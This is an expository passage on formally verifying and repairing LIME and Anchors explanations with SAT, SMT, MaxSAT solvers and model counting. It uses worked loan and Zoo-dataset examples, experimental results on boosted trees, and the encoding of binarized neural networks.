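# Formal guarantees for LIME and Anchors: verifying and repairing explanations of neural networks

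## What LIME and Anchors report, and what could be guaranteed

A post-hoc local explanation is an account of one prediction by a trained machine-learning model. The model may be a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees, too large for anyone to follow step by step. The explanation names a few input features as the ones that mattered for that prediction, sometimes with a weight on each. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Anchors, both by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, are two popular programs that produce such explanations. Each runs the model on altered copies of the input and builds an explanation from the resulting predictions, without using the model's internals.

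LIME and Anchors work on almost any classifier, but because they build explanations from samples, an explanation can fail on an input they never sampled. Since about 2018, researchers in automated reasoning have asked for proof that the features in an explanation determine the prediction. A small invented model illustrates what such a proof covers and how it differs from what LIME and Anchors offer. The model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no past default or a guarantor. It approves one applicant who has a high income, no past default and no guarantor.

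### LIME: a linear model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to approximate a complicated model near a single input x with a model simple enough to read. LIME first rewrites x as a list x′ of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of similar pixels in an image, with a 1 for each part present. It then switches off a random selection of those parts to get a perturbed copy z′, turns z′ back into an ordinary input z, and records the model's output f(z), usually the probability of the class in question. Copies close to the original count for more. Their weight is

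π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.

To these weighted data LIME fits a simple model g, in practice a linear one, g(z′) = w · z′. It looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The first term is a weighted squared error, so it is small when g agrees with the model on nearby copies. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite when g has more than K non-zero weights, which limits the explanation to K features. Solving this exactly is intractable, so LIME picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then learns their weights by least squares. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes for an image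 network.

LIME gives the user a short list of features with signed weights. In the LIME paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" in favour and "no fatigue" against. The objective above rewards a small average error over a neighbourhood, so features can carry large weights without settling the prediction. The list therefore doesn't support the claim that the model predicted flu *because of* the sneezing and the headache, and would do so for anyone with both, though it is easily read that way. To test LIME's output as a claim of this kind, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, had to specify how many features it should list. They gave LIME the size of an explanation that they had already proved minimal, and treated the features it returned as a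 set.

The loan model shows how loosely the weights and the logic connect. Each of the three features either keeps the applicant's value (1) or flips (0), which makes eight possible copies. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

0.75 · (high income) + 0.25 · (no default) − 0.25 · (no guarantor),

and with K = 1 LIME would report high income alone. Now let σ shrink until only the application itself and the three copies one flip away still matter. The fit, this time with a constant term of −1, gives weights of 1, 1 and 0. The absence of a default has gone from a third of the weight of income to the same weight, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The narrow fit happens to pick out the two features that matter here. The wide one gives a score of 0.5 to a high-income applicant with a default and no guarantor, whom the model refuses.

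Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, so the correct features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a simple model uses, but it is weaker evidence about large neural networks and no evidence about whether the recovered features suffice for the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fit on the samples and showing that estimate to the user. Later experience has confirmed their concern. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) groups the many attempted improvements by the fault each addresses, including poor agreement with the model (low fidelity)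 and explanations that change from one run to the next.

### Anchors: a rule with a statistical promise

Two years after LIME, the same three researchers replaced the weights with a rule in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Their motivation was that users cannot tell which other inputs a linear explanation applies to. In the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the input, such as "the text contains *not* and *bad*", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The anchor does not apply to inputs that fail these conditions.

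Two quantities describe an anchor A, both relative to a distribution D of perturbed inputs z:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) given that z matches A )

coverage(A) = P( z matches A ).

The user sets a threshold τ for precision, 0.95 in the paper. Since nobody can compute the exact precision of an arbitrary black box, Anchors works with a weaker condition,

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05,

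and looks for the rule of highest coverage that meets it. Two probabilities sit inside one another here. The inner one, precision, is the share of matching perturbed inputs that keep the prediction. The outer one concerns the luck of Anchors' own sampling, which may, with probability at most δ, make a poor rule look good. Raising the confidence 1 − δ makes the estimate of precision more trustworthy. It does nothing about the inputs on which the rule fails.

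The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Each step has many candidates, and every test of a candidate requires a query to the model, so Anchors treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. One pull draws a perturbed input that matches the rule, runs the model on it, and returns 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate and repeatedly samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which the paper sets at 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader is then within ε of the best candidate.

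That comparison only ranks the candidates. If the leader's interval contains τ, Anchors keeps sampling until the interval lies on one side. It also keeps ten candidates at each step, so that one bad early choice does not ruin the search, and returns the rule with the most coverage among those that pass. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of x is trivially an anchor. Near a decision boundary, the result can be almost that long. For one person whom an income model gave a 0.57 probability of earning above $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, found that sampling takes up most of the running time, and that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings.

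Anchors' precision guarantee applies to samples from D, which differs by type of data. For text, Anchors replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For tables, it draws the other values from a validation dataset. For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and lays another picture over the rest, which Ribeiro and colleagues call a quite unrealistic distribution. When they checked anchors on held-out rows of three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model each, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME's linear model applied to any new row. Two of the nine Anchors averages fell slightly below 95%, which doesn't violate the guarantee because it covers D, and the held-out rows are a different sample.

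For the loan model, the dependence can be calculated by hand. The rule "high income" fixes one feature, and the other two vary independently. The table lists the four possible applications, first with both features uniform, then with a default having probability 0.04 and a guarantor 0.5.

| Past default | Guarantor | Decision | Probability, uniform | Probability, defaults rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
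| no | no | approve | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| no | yes | approve | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| yes | yes | approve | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| yes | no | refuse | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The rule "high income" has a precision of 0.75 under the uniform distribution and 0.98 when defaults are rare. With a threshold of 0.95, Anchors would reject the rule in the first case and add "no past default". In the second, it would accept the rule as it stands, and adding conditions could only reduce coverage. Both decisions are correct by the definition.

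### Explanations that force the prediction

In both columns of the table, a high-income applicant with a default and no guarantor is refused, so high income does not guarantee approval at any precision below 1. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses logic to define what would. It translates the model into a formula M that is true exactly when the model gives a particular output for a particular input, and writes the input as a list of feature values. A subset E of those values is sufficient for the predicted class c if E and M together entail c, that is, if every input that agrees with E receives c. An abductive explanation, which logicians call a prime implicant, is a sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if any value is removed.

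Testing whether E is sufficient takes one question to a solver, the entailment check. The question is whether the formula

E ∧ M ∧ (class ≠ c)

has any solution. If it has none, E is sufficient, and the solver has proved it. If it has one, the solution is a counterexample, an input that matches the explanation and receives a different prediction. Counterexamples to real anchors can be quite ordinary. Ignatiev and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, ran Anchors on a small tree model that sorts animals into classes, and for a pit viper it returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

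General-purpose solvers answer such questions. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, which is needed, for example, to represent the numerical scores that a tree ensemble adds up. Both can take exponential time in the worst case but are often much faster. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* points out that they can also produce a proof that a separate program can check, so the user doesn't have to trust the solver either.

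Neural network verifiers are more specialised. A verifier takes a network, a description of the allowed inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs, and determines whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that this problem can be solved exactly for piecewise linear networks, such as those with the common ReLU activation, but that it is NP-complete. Many verifiers therefore compute outer bounds on the outputs. In the paper's toy example, a network has three inputs. Two are fixed and the third ranges from 0 to 1. Passing these intervals through the layers puts the score of the predicted class between 46 and 55 and the score of the other class between 15 and 22. The intervals do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient. If they had overlapped, the bounds alone would not have shown whether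 the two inputs were sufficient, because outer bounds can be wider than the true range of outputs. Verifiers vary considerably in speed, and a yearly competition compares them on common hardware and file formats. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

An entailment check makes it simple to find an abductive explanation. The procedure starts with all the input's feature values and goes through them one at a time, removing each value if the remaining ones are still sufficient. For the loan applicant, the starting set is high income, no default and no guarantor.

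- Without "no guarantor", the model still approves every matching application, so that value goes.
- Without "no default", the solver returns the applicant with a default and no guarantor, so the value stays.
- Without "high income", any low-income applicant is a counterexample, so this stays too.

What remains is "high income and no default", and it does force approval.

The procedure needs one check per feature, and its result is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A smaller explanation that uses different features may still exist. Finding a cardinality-minimal explanation, one with the fewest features, is harder and can take exponentially many checks. An input can also have more than one abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues give a model that takes two integers and outputs 2 when both are zero or less and 1 otherwise. For the input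 (3, 2), either number alone guarantees the output 1, so an explanation that names only the first number doesn't show the user that the second would also be enough.

The 2019 paper also defines labels for explanations produced by other methods. For the loan applicant, "high income" is optimistic because it is insufficient. The full list of three values is pessimistic because it is sufficient but contains one redundant value. "High income and no default" is realistic because it is sufficient and subset-minimal. A solver can also repair an optimistic explanation by finding a sufficient one close to it.

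### All inputs, nearby inputs, most inputs

"These features explain the prediction" can mean any of three things, and a proof of one claim may be of little use to someone who needs another.

The strongest guarantee is that the prediction never changes, whatever values the remaining features take. Abductive explanations originally gave this guarantee, which suits small tables of categorical data. For a photograph, it means that every pixel outside the explanation can take any value. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), researchers had to add locality constraints to get meaningful explanations of complex models such as neural networks, first for language and then for images.

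With such constraints, the claim becomes that the prediction never changes within a bounded domain. Bassan and colleagues state it for a ball of radius ε around x. If the features in a set S keep their values in x and the others take their values from any point in the ball, the predicted class stays the same. Explanations of this form are called robust explanations. The proof still allows no exceptions inside the ball, but it doesn't cover anything outside it. If the radius is too small to include any realistic change, the guarantee is true but useless.

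Anchors makes a claim of the third kind, that the prediction changes with probability at most 1 − τ. It bases the claim on samples, so the claim comes with a confidence level. For some models, model counting can instead give the number of matching inputs that keep the prediction, either exactly or within a known error. There are also theorems about what can be established about a black box from queries alone.

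A proof for all inputs also holds on any smaller domain and gives precision 1 under any distribution. Conversely, a precision of exactly 1 implies sufficiency if there are finitely many inputs and each has a nonzero probability, but sampling cannot show that a precision is exactly 1. Under the rare-default distribution, for example, the probability that fifty random high-income applicants are all approved is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, even though a high-income applicant can be refused.

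One counterexample does not make an anchor wrong, because Ribeiro and colleagues defined anchors to hold "almost always". Ignatiev grants that local explanations are meant to be local, but doubts how useful they are to a person making a decision if they fail elsewhere without warning. A lender that wants to know how its model treats typical applicants can reasonably settle for a precision of 0.98. But an applicant in the remaining 2% has a high income, reads that high income explains approvals, and is refused. Sufficiency would serve that applicant better, but proving it requires giving a solver the model itself in a form it can process, while LIME and Anchors need only the model's outputs.

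Precision depends on the distribution, which is why "high income" could go from 0.75 to 0.98 without any change to the model. Sufficiency depends only on which inputs the domain contains, not on how often they occur. Suppose the lender considers an application from someone with a past default only if a guarantor signs it. The domain then no longer contains the combination that the model refused, a past default without a guarantor, so "high income" alone guarantees approval for every application in the domain.

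## Boosted trees: testing explanations with a solver and repairing them

XPlainer, a program from a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, was the first to repair explanations from LIME and Anchors. It works on boosted trees, not neural networks. A boosted tree model is a collection of small decision trees. Each tree belongs to one class and adds a score to that class's total, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Ignatiev and colleagues trained their models with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds the trees in sequence so that each new tree compensates for errors of the earlier ones.

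The work still matters for neural networks because XPlainer's procedures use the model only through the entailment check. Anyone who can run that check on another kind of model can reuse the procedures unchanged. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the approach as open to any predictor that can be written as a mathematical model. However, each check can take too much computation. When Ignatiev reviewed the field in 2020, solvers could explain boosted trees of practical size but only modestly sized neural networks.

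### A model small enough to check by hand

The Zoo dataset describes animals by features such as hair, eggs and number of legs, and sorts them into seven classes. Ignatiev and colleagues' running example is a deliberately simple model of this dataset, with one tree per class and one question per tree. The table gives the score for each answer, rounded to four decimal places, followed by the scores of a pit viper and a toad.

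| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| mammal | milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
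| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile and the toad as an amphibian, in each case because only one class has a positive score. (The 2019 paper prints 0.3615 for an animal that gives milk, while Ignatiev's later overview has 0.3115. Both values lead to the same explanations.)

To put such a model to an SMT solver, XPlainer writes down how it computes its scores. It introduces a true/false variable for each yes/no feature, a number r for the contribution of each tree, and a number v for the total of each class. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its leaves becomes an implication. The amphibian tree has two paths:

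tail → r₁ = −0.0547

not tail → r₁ = 0.0079.

Another equation sets each class's total to the sum of its trees' contributions. Here each class has one tree, so v₁ = r₁. All these constraints together form the formula M. The prediction "reptile" is the statement that v₇ is greater than each of v₁ to v₆. To test an explanation E, XPlainer uses the solver to search for values that satisfy E and M but make that statement false.

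For a categorical feature with more than two values, XPlainer uses one true/false variable per category and requires exactly one of them to be true. For a numerical feature, it uses one variable per threshold in the trees. A model that tests age only at 28 and 40 cannot distinguish an applicant of 30 from one of 33. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* that, in general, a solver has to reason only about the intervals between thresholds. A finite search can therefore prove something about infinitely many inputs. The formulas also stay manageable. Fifty trees of depth 3 have at most eight leaves each, so they add at most 400 implications for a class.

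### Deletion, validation, repair and refinement

XPlainer can also compute an explanation from scratch, using the deletion procedure from the loan example. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrate this on a bear. Ten of the dataset's seventeen columns, including the animal's name, never appear in the trees, so XPlainer can discard them without a check. It then tries to remove "no feathers". The solver finds no counterexample, because "milk" gives the mammal class 0.3115 and the bird class can score at most 0.2853. Next, XPlainer tries to remove "milk". With feathers and milk both free to vary, the solver constructs a feathered animal without milk that the model would classify as a bird, so "milk" has to stay. All the other values can be removed, which leaves "milk" as the whole explanation.

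The pit viper needs a much longer explanation. The reptile class scores at most 0.0290, and each of five other classes scores more than that whenever the answer to its question favours it. A sufficient explanation has to rule out all five, so it must contain "no feathers", "no milk", "no fins", "backbone" and "no legs" (the model only uses the fact that the number of legs isn't six). The remaining class is amphibian, for which an animal without a tail scores 0.0079. This is less than 0.0290 but more than −0.0445, the reptile score of an animal that isn't venomous. The explanation therefore also needs either "venomous", which keeps the reptile score high, or "tail", which keeps the amphibian score low. There are exactly two subset-minimal explanations, and both have six features.

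The version with "tail" is a little odd. It guarantees "reptile" even for an animal that isn't venomous, whose reptile score of −0.0445 is still higher than the −0.0537 for mammal and the lower scores of the other classes. The model has a strong sign for mammals and none for reptiles, which it mostly recognises by elimination. A reader can tell this without seeing the trees, because one explanation is just "milk" and the other needs six features.

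Validation runs one entailment check on an explanation from LIME or Anchors. Anchors' rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins", but a toad and a sparrow also meet these conditions, and the model classifies neither as a reptile. The scores in the table show that only two of the four conditions affect the prediction, since no tree tests for hair or teeth. Those two exclude mammals and fish but leave the remaining five questions open. The five answers can combine in 32 ways, and the model predicts "reptile" for only three of them. The solver can list further counterexamples, which give the user some idea of when the explanation fails.

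If validation fails, XPlainer tries to repair the explanation by searching for a sufficient one that keeps as much of the original as it can. The deletion procedure starts from all the values of the input and first tries to remove those outside the heuristic explanation. Only then does it test the values that LIME or Anchors chose. This order favours the original explanation because earlier removals may make the values tested later necessary.

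For the pit viper, the values outside the anchor that the model uses are "no feathers", "backbone", "venomous", "no legs" and "tail".

- Without "no feathers", the solver finds a bird, so the value stays.
- Without "backbone", it finds an invertebrate, so this stays too.
- Without "venomous", reptile still wins, because "tail" is still there to hold the amphibian score down. The value goes.
- Without "no legs", the solver finds a bug.
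- Without "tail", it finds an amphibian, now that nothing guarantees the animal is venomous.

XPlainer then drops "no hair" and "not toothed" from the anchor because the model doesn't use them. It keeps "no milk" and "no fins" because the model could otherwise predict a mammal or a fish. The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail", the same six features that Ignatiev and colleagues report. If XPlainer had tested "tail" before "venomous", the explanation would have included "venomous" instead of "tail".

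An explanation that passes validation may still contain unnecessary features. Refinement runs the deletion procedure again, starting from the features in the heuristic explanation instead of the whole input. An anchor with four conditions therefore needs at most four checks, and the result is always a subset of the original explanation. An explanation is optimistic if it fails validation, pessimistic if refinement shortens it, and realistic if refinement leaves it unchanged.

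### Why the repair may not be the closest one

Ignatiev and colleagues do not claim that a repair changes as little as possible, and a variant of the loan model shows how it can change more than necessary. Suppose the lender approves applicants with a high income and either no past default or both a guarantor and savings. One applicant has all four, and the explanation to repair is "high income". If XPlainer first tries to remove "no past default", the removal passes the solver's check, since the guarantor and savings suffice. XPlainer can then remove neither of those two, so the repair adds both. Adding "no past default" alone would have been enough, and XPlainer would have found that repair if it had tried to remove the guarantor first.

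Trying every order, or every set of features, is feasible for four features but not for forty, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that a much better method exists. A question belongs to the class NP if a "yes" is easy to verify once someone supplies a solution. "Is there a counterexample to this explanation?" is such a question, since we can check the toad by running the model on it. Deletion and repair require answering it once per feature. Searching for the closest repair requires answering a harder question, whether there is a set of features within a given number of changes such that *every* matching input keeps the prediction. "There is a set such that for every input" is the typical form of a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. Ignatiev and colleagues cite known results that place closely related problems there, and conclude that an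 efficient method is unlikely.

The smallest explanation is hard to find for the same reason. Ignatiev and colleagues noted in 2018 that computing a shortest prime implicant, the logical counterpart of a cardinality-minimal explanation, is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. XPlainer can still look for one by collecting counterexamples. Besides its name, the toad differs from the pit viper in whether it is a predator, whether it is venomous, how many legs it has and whether it has a tail. Any sufficient explanation must include the pit viper's value for at least one of these four features, or the toad would match it. XPlainer chooses the smallest set of features that covers every counterexample found so far and tests it with the solver. If the solver returns a new counterexample, XPlainer adds it and chooses again. This process ends with a smallest explanation, but it can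 take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

Even the modest guarantee of subset-minimality is hard to verify. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation of a boosted tree prediction is complete for Dᴾ, a class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question. A proof has to show both that no counterexample exists and that one would appear if any feature were removed. They first prove hardness for random forests, which predict by majority vote. They take any logical formula that is true when at least one of n conditions holds, and build a tree for each condition that votes 1 if the condition holds. They add n − 1 trees that always vote 1, so that a single true condition produces a majority. Explaining the forest is then as hard as finding a prime implicant of the formula. A boosted tree model can imitate the forest,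 so the hardness result applies to boosted trees too.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, explaining an ensemble is intractable even if each of its members has constant size. Efficient methods do exist for ensembles with only a small number of decision trees. The difficulty comes from adding up many trees, which is also what makes the ensemble accurate.

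### How often LIME and Anchors were insufficient

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both explainers on five public datasets. *Adult* is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, *lending* whether a loan on the Lending Club website will turn out badly, and *recidivism* whether people released from North Carolina prisons will reoffend. *Compas* also concerns the risk of reoffending, and *german* concerns credit risk. For each dataset they trained an XGBoost model on 80% of the rows, with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. More or deeper trees did not make the models much more accurate. They then explained the prediction for every distinct row with LIME and with Anchors, and passed each explanation to XPlainer, which used the SMT solver Z3.

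LIME had some help, because it received the size of a subset-minimal explanation for each input. Anchors had to choose its own length.

| Dataset | Distinct inputs | LIME optimistic | LIME pessimistic | LIME realistic | Anchors optimistic | Anchors pessimistic | Anchors realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
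| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both tools were optimistic. Anchors did worse than LIME on those four, which is surprising because Ribeiro and colleagues had designed it as an improvement and measured much higher precision for it. The advantage given to LIME probably explains part of this. Anchors also favours high coverage, which encourages short rules, and short rules are rarely sufficient.

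The sizes of the explanations support this. The next table gives the average sizes of the anchors, the subset-minimal explanations that XPlainer made by repairing or refining them, and the cardinality-minimal explanations.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Anchor | Subset-minimal | Cardinality-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
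| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On *german*, no prediction has a sufficient explanation with fewer than three features, and the average is 6.3, so an anchor with one or two conditions cannot be sufficient, however well Anchors chooses them. On *lending*, by contrast, predictions typically depend on one or two features. A short rule can capture them completely, and 97% of the anchors were already sufficient and minimal. The error rate seems to depend at least as much on how many features a model combines as on the quality of the explainer.

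A subset-minimal explanation can be longer than the shortest sufficient one, as LIME's pessimistic explanations show. LIME listed exactly as many features as a subset-minimal explanation had, yet a fifth of its lists on *compas* remained sufficient after at least one feature was removed. In each of those cases, a sufficient explanation existed with fewer features than the subset-minimal one.

Ignatiev's 2020 overview adds figures for SHAP, another popular explainer, which uses a rule from game theory to assign each feature a share of the prediction. Between 17.0% (*lending*) and 85.9% (*recidivism*) of its explanations were insufficient. SHAP's explanations were redundant more often than those of LIME and Anchors on every dataset, including 37.0% of them on *german*. These failures are therefore not limited to LIME and Anchors, and Ignatiev conjectures that any heuristic method that ignores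 the model's internals is prone to them.

These experiments show less clearly what users gain from a repair. Ignatiev and colleagues consider subset-minimal explanations still readable because they contain 15% to 50% of the features on average, but they did not test this with readers. On *german*, the repair turns a rule with about two conditions into one with nine. They report the size of the repaired explanations but not how many of the original conditions remained, so the tables don't show whether testing the features outside the anchor first kept the repairs close to the anchors.

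### Running time

On all datasets except *german*, validation took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per input on average, less than Anchors had taken to produce the rule. A subset-minimal repair took another 0.12 to 0.41 seconds, about as long as LIME takes to produce one explanation.

On *german*, which has 21 features, validation took 1.33 seconds on average, a subset-minimal repair 8.26 seconds, and a cardinality-minimal repair 63.02 seconds. The cardinality-minimal mode ignores the anchor and computes a smallest explanation from scratch, so its result is shorter (6.3 features instead of 9.0) but not more faithful to what the user saw before. For someone who wants to correct an existing explanation, the subset-minimal repair is the better choice because it is faster and more faithful to the original.

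Most of the solver's work is comparing sums of many real numbers. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) introduced an encoding that avoids these comparisons. A MaxSAT solver uses only true/false variables. It must satisfy one set of conditions and, within those limits, maximizes the total weight of the optional conditions it satisfies. The encoding has a variable for each leaf and uses the leaf scores as weights. For each rival class, the solver finds the input that matches the explanation and gives the rival the largest lead over the predicted class. If this lead is negative for every rival, the explanation is sufficient. For the repaired pit viper explanation, the closest rival is mammal, whose largest lead is −0.0537 − (−0.0445) = −0.0092.

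Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver can stop once the sign is certain, usually before it finds the exact maximum. It also reuses information from one check in the next, which helps because the checks in a deletion run differ only in which features are held fixed. On 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class of depth 3 or 4, the MaxSAT version took an average of 3.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.7 for the SMT version and 10.2 for Anchors. The speedup was largest on the hardest inputs. On a dataset with 40 features and 11 classes, the SMT version took up to 24 minutes for one explanation, while the MaxSAT version always took less than a minute.

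For ensembles of this size, a proof can take less computation than a statistical estimate. But SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the trees become more numerous and deeper, as Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva acknowledge in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*. They turn to ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure. Anchors doesn't have this scaling limit because it only has to run the model.

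### Does a counterexample anywhere count?

A defender of LIME and Anchors can reply that neither tool promised sufficiency, so a figure of 99.7% optimistic anchors is not an error rate. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising that explanations computed locally fail over the whole input space.

The objection is right that the percentages measure only the share of explanations with at least one counterexample, so an anchor that fails on one combination in a million counts as much as one that fails on half of them. The solver also searches a huge space. If each of the 21 features in *german* had only two values, there would be more than two million combinations, compared with 1,000 rows of data. Many of the combinations describe no real person, just as some of the 29 that refute the pit viper's anchor describe feathered creatures with six legs. A solver can leave out impossible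 inputs if it is given rules that exclude them, but nobody supplied such rules in these experiments.

The argument for taking the counterexamples seriously depends on how people read an anchor. An anchor has the form of an if-then rule and doesn't mention a distribution. Its conditions are supposed to tell the user which inputs it covers, and the pit viper's rule covers the toad. The toad is a row of the dataset, not an artefact of the solver, and Ignatiev reports that he and his colleagues found many more like it. The argument is weaker for LIME, which gives a list of weights instead of a rule.

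The 2019 results show only that, for most predictions on four of the five datasets, the features that LIME and Anchors named did not determine the model's output. An entailment check stops at the first counterexample, so it cannot establish how many inputs share those features but get a different prediction, or whether an anchor's claimed precision of 95% or more is accurate.

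## Binarized neural networks: counting how often an anchor holds

One counterexample, a toad, was enough for the pit viper's anchor to fail an entailment check. Counting shows how often the anchor holds. The model predicts "reptile" for only 3 of the 32 combinations of answers that the anchor leaves open, so the rule has a precision of about 9% if every combination is weighted equally.

Thirty-two combinations are easy to list, but a neural network with dozens of inputs has far too many. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) therefore checks the precision that Anchors reports with each rule by using a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has without listing them all. The paper studies binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and activations take only the values −1 and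 1, because logic can represent these networks exactly. BNNs also need little memory, which makes them attractive for phones and embedded devices.

### Precision as a ratio of two counts

Narodytska and colleagues join three formulas into one:

P(x, s) = Network(x, s) ∧ Anchor(x) ∧ Valid(x).

Here x is an input, written as a list of true/false values, and s is a class. Network(x, s) is true exactly when the network assigns class s to x. Anchor(x) is true when x meets the conditions of the rule, and Valid(x) is true when x belongs to the input domain. If #F stands for the number of solutions of a formula F, and c is the class that the anchor is supposed to explain, then

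precision = #(P ∧ s = c) / #P.

The network gives each input exactly one class, so #P is the number of valid inputs that match the anchor. In the loan model, four applications match "high income" and the lender approves three of them, so the precision is 3/4. If Valid excludes applicants with a past default and no guarantor, both counts are 3 and the precision is 1.

Valid can allow every combination of feature values, only inputs close to the one explained, or only inputs that meet a user's own restrictions. A BNN receives a categorical feature as one true/false input per category, so Valid must also require that exactly one of them is true. For images, Narodytska and colleagues concede that a suitable formula may not exist, since it would have to define which grids of pixels are real pictures.

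Counting solutions, known as model counting, is much harder than finding one. It is complete for the class #P, and an efficient method for it would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the closest-repair problem for boosted trees. Restricting the problem to BNNs doesn't make counting easier in the worst case, because Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that any counting problem for a logical formula can be turned into one for a BNN with the same answer.

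### From a neuron to a formula

The translation of the network comes from Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, who describe it as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. A BNN is a chain of blocks. Each neuron in a block takes a list x of −1s and 1s and applies three steps:

- a linear step, y = a · x + b, where every entry of a is −1 or 1 and b is a real number;
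- batch normalization, which rescales the result with constants learned in training, z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ;
- binarization, which outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Real numbers appear in the middle, and a SAT solver cannot handle them. But only the sign of z leaves the block. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 means the same as

a · x ≥ μ − b − γσ/α.

The left side is a sum of −1s and 1s, so it is always a whole number. The right side is constant once training is over. Rounding it up to a whole number doesn't change which inputs satisfy the inequality, because a · x can't lie between the original constant and the rounded one. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the same argument applies.

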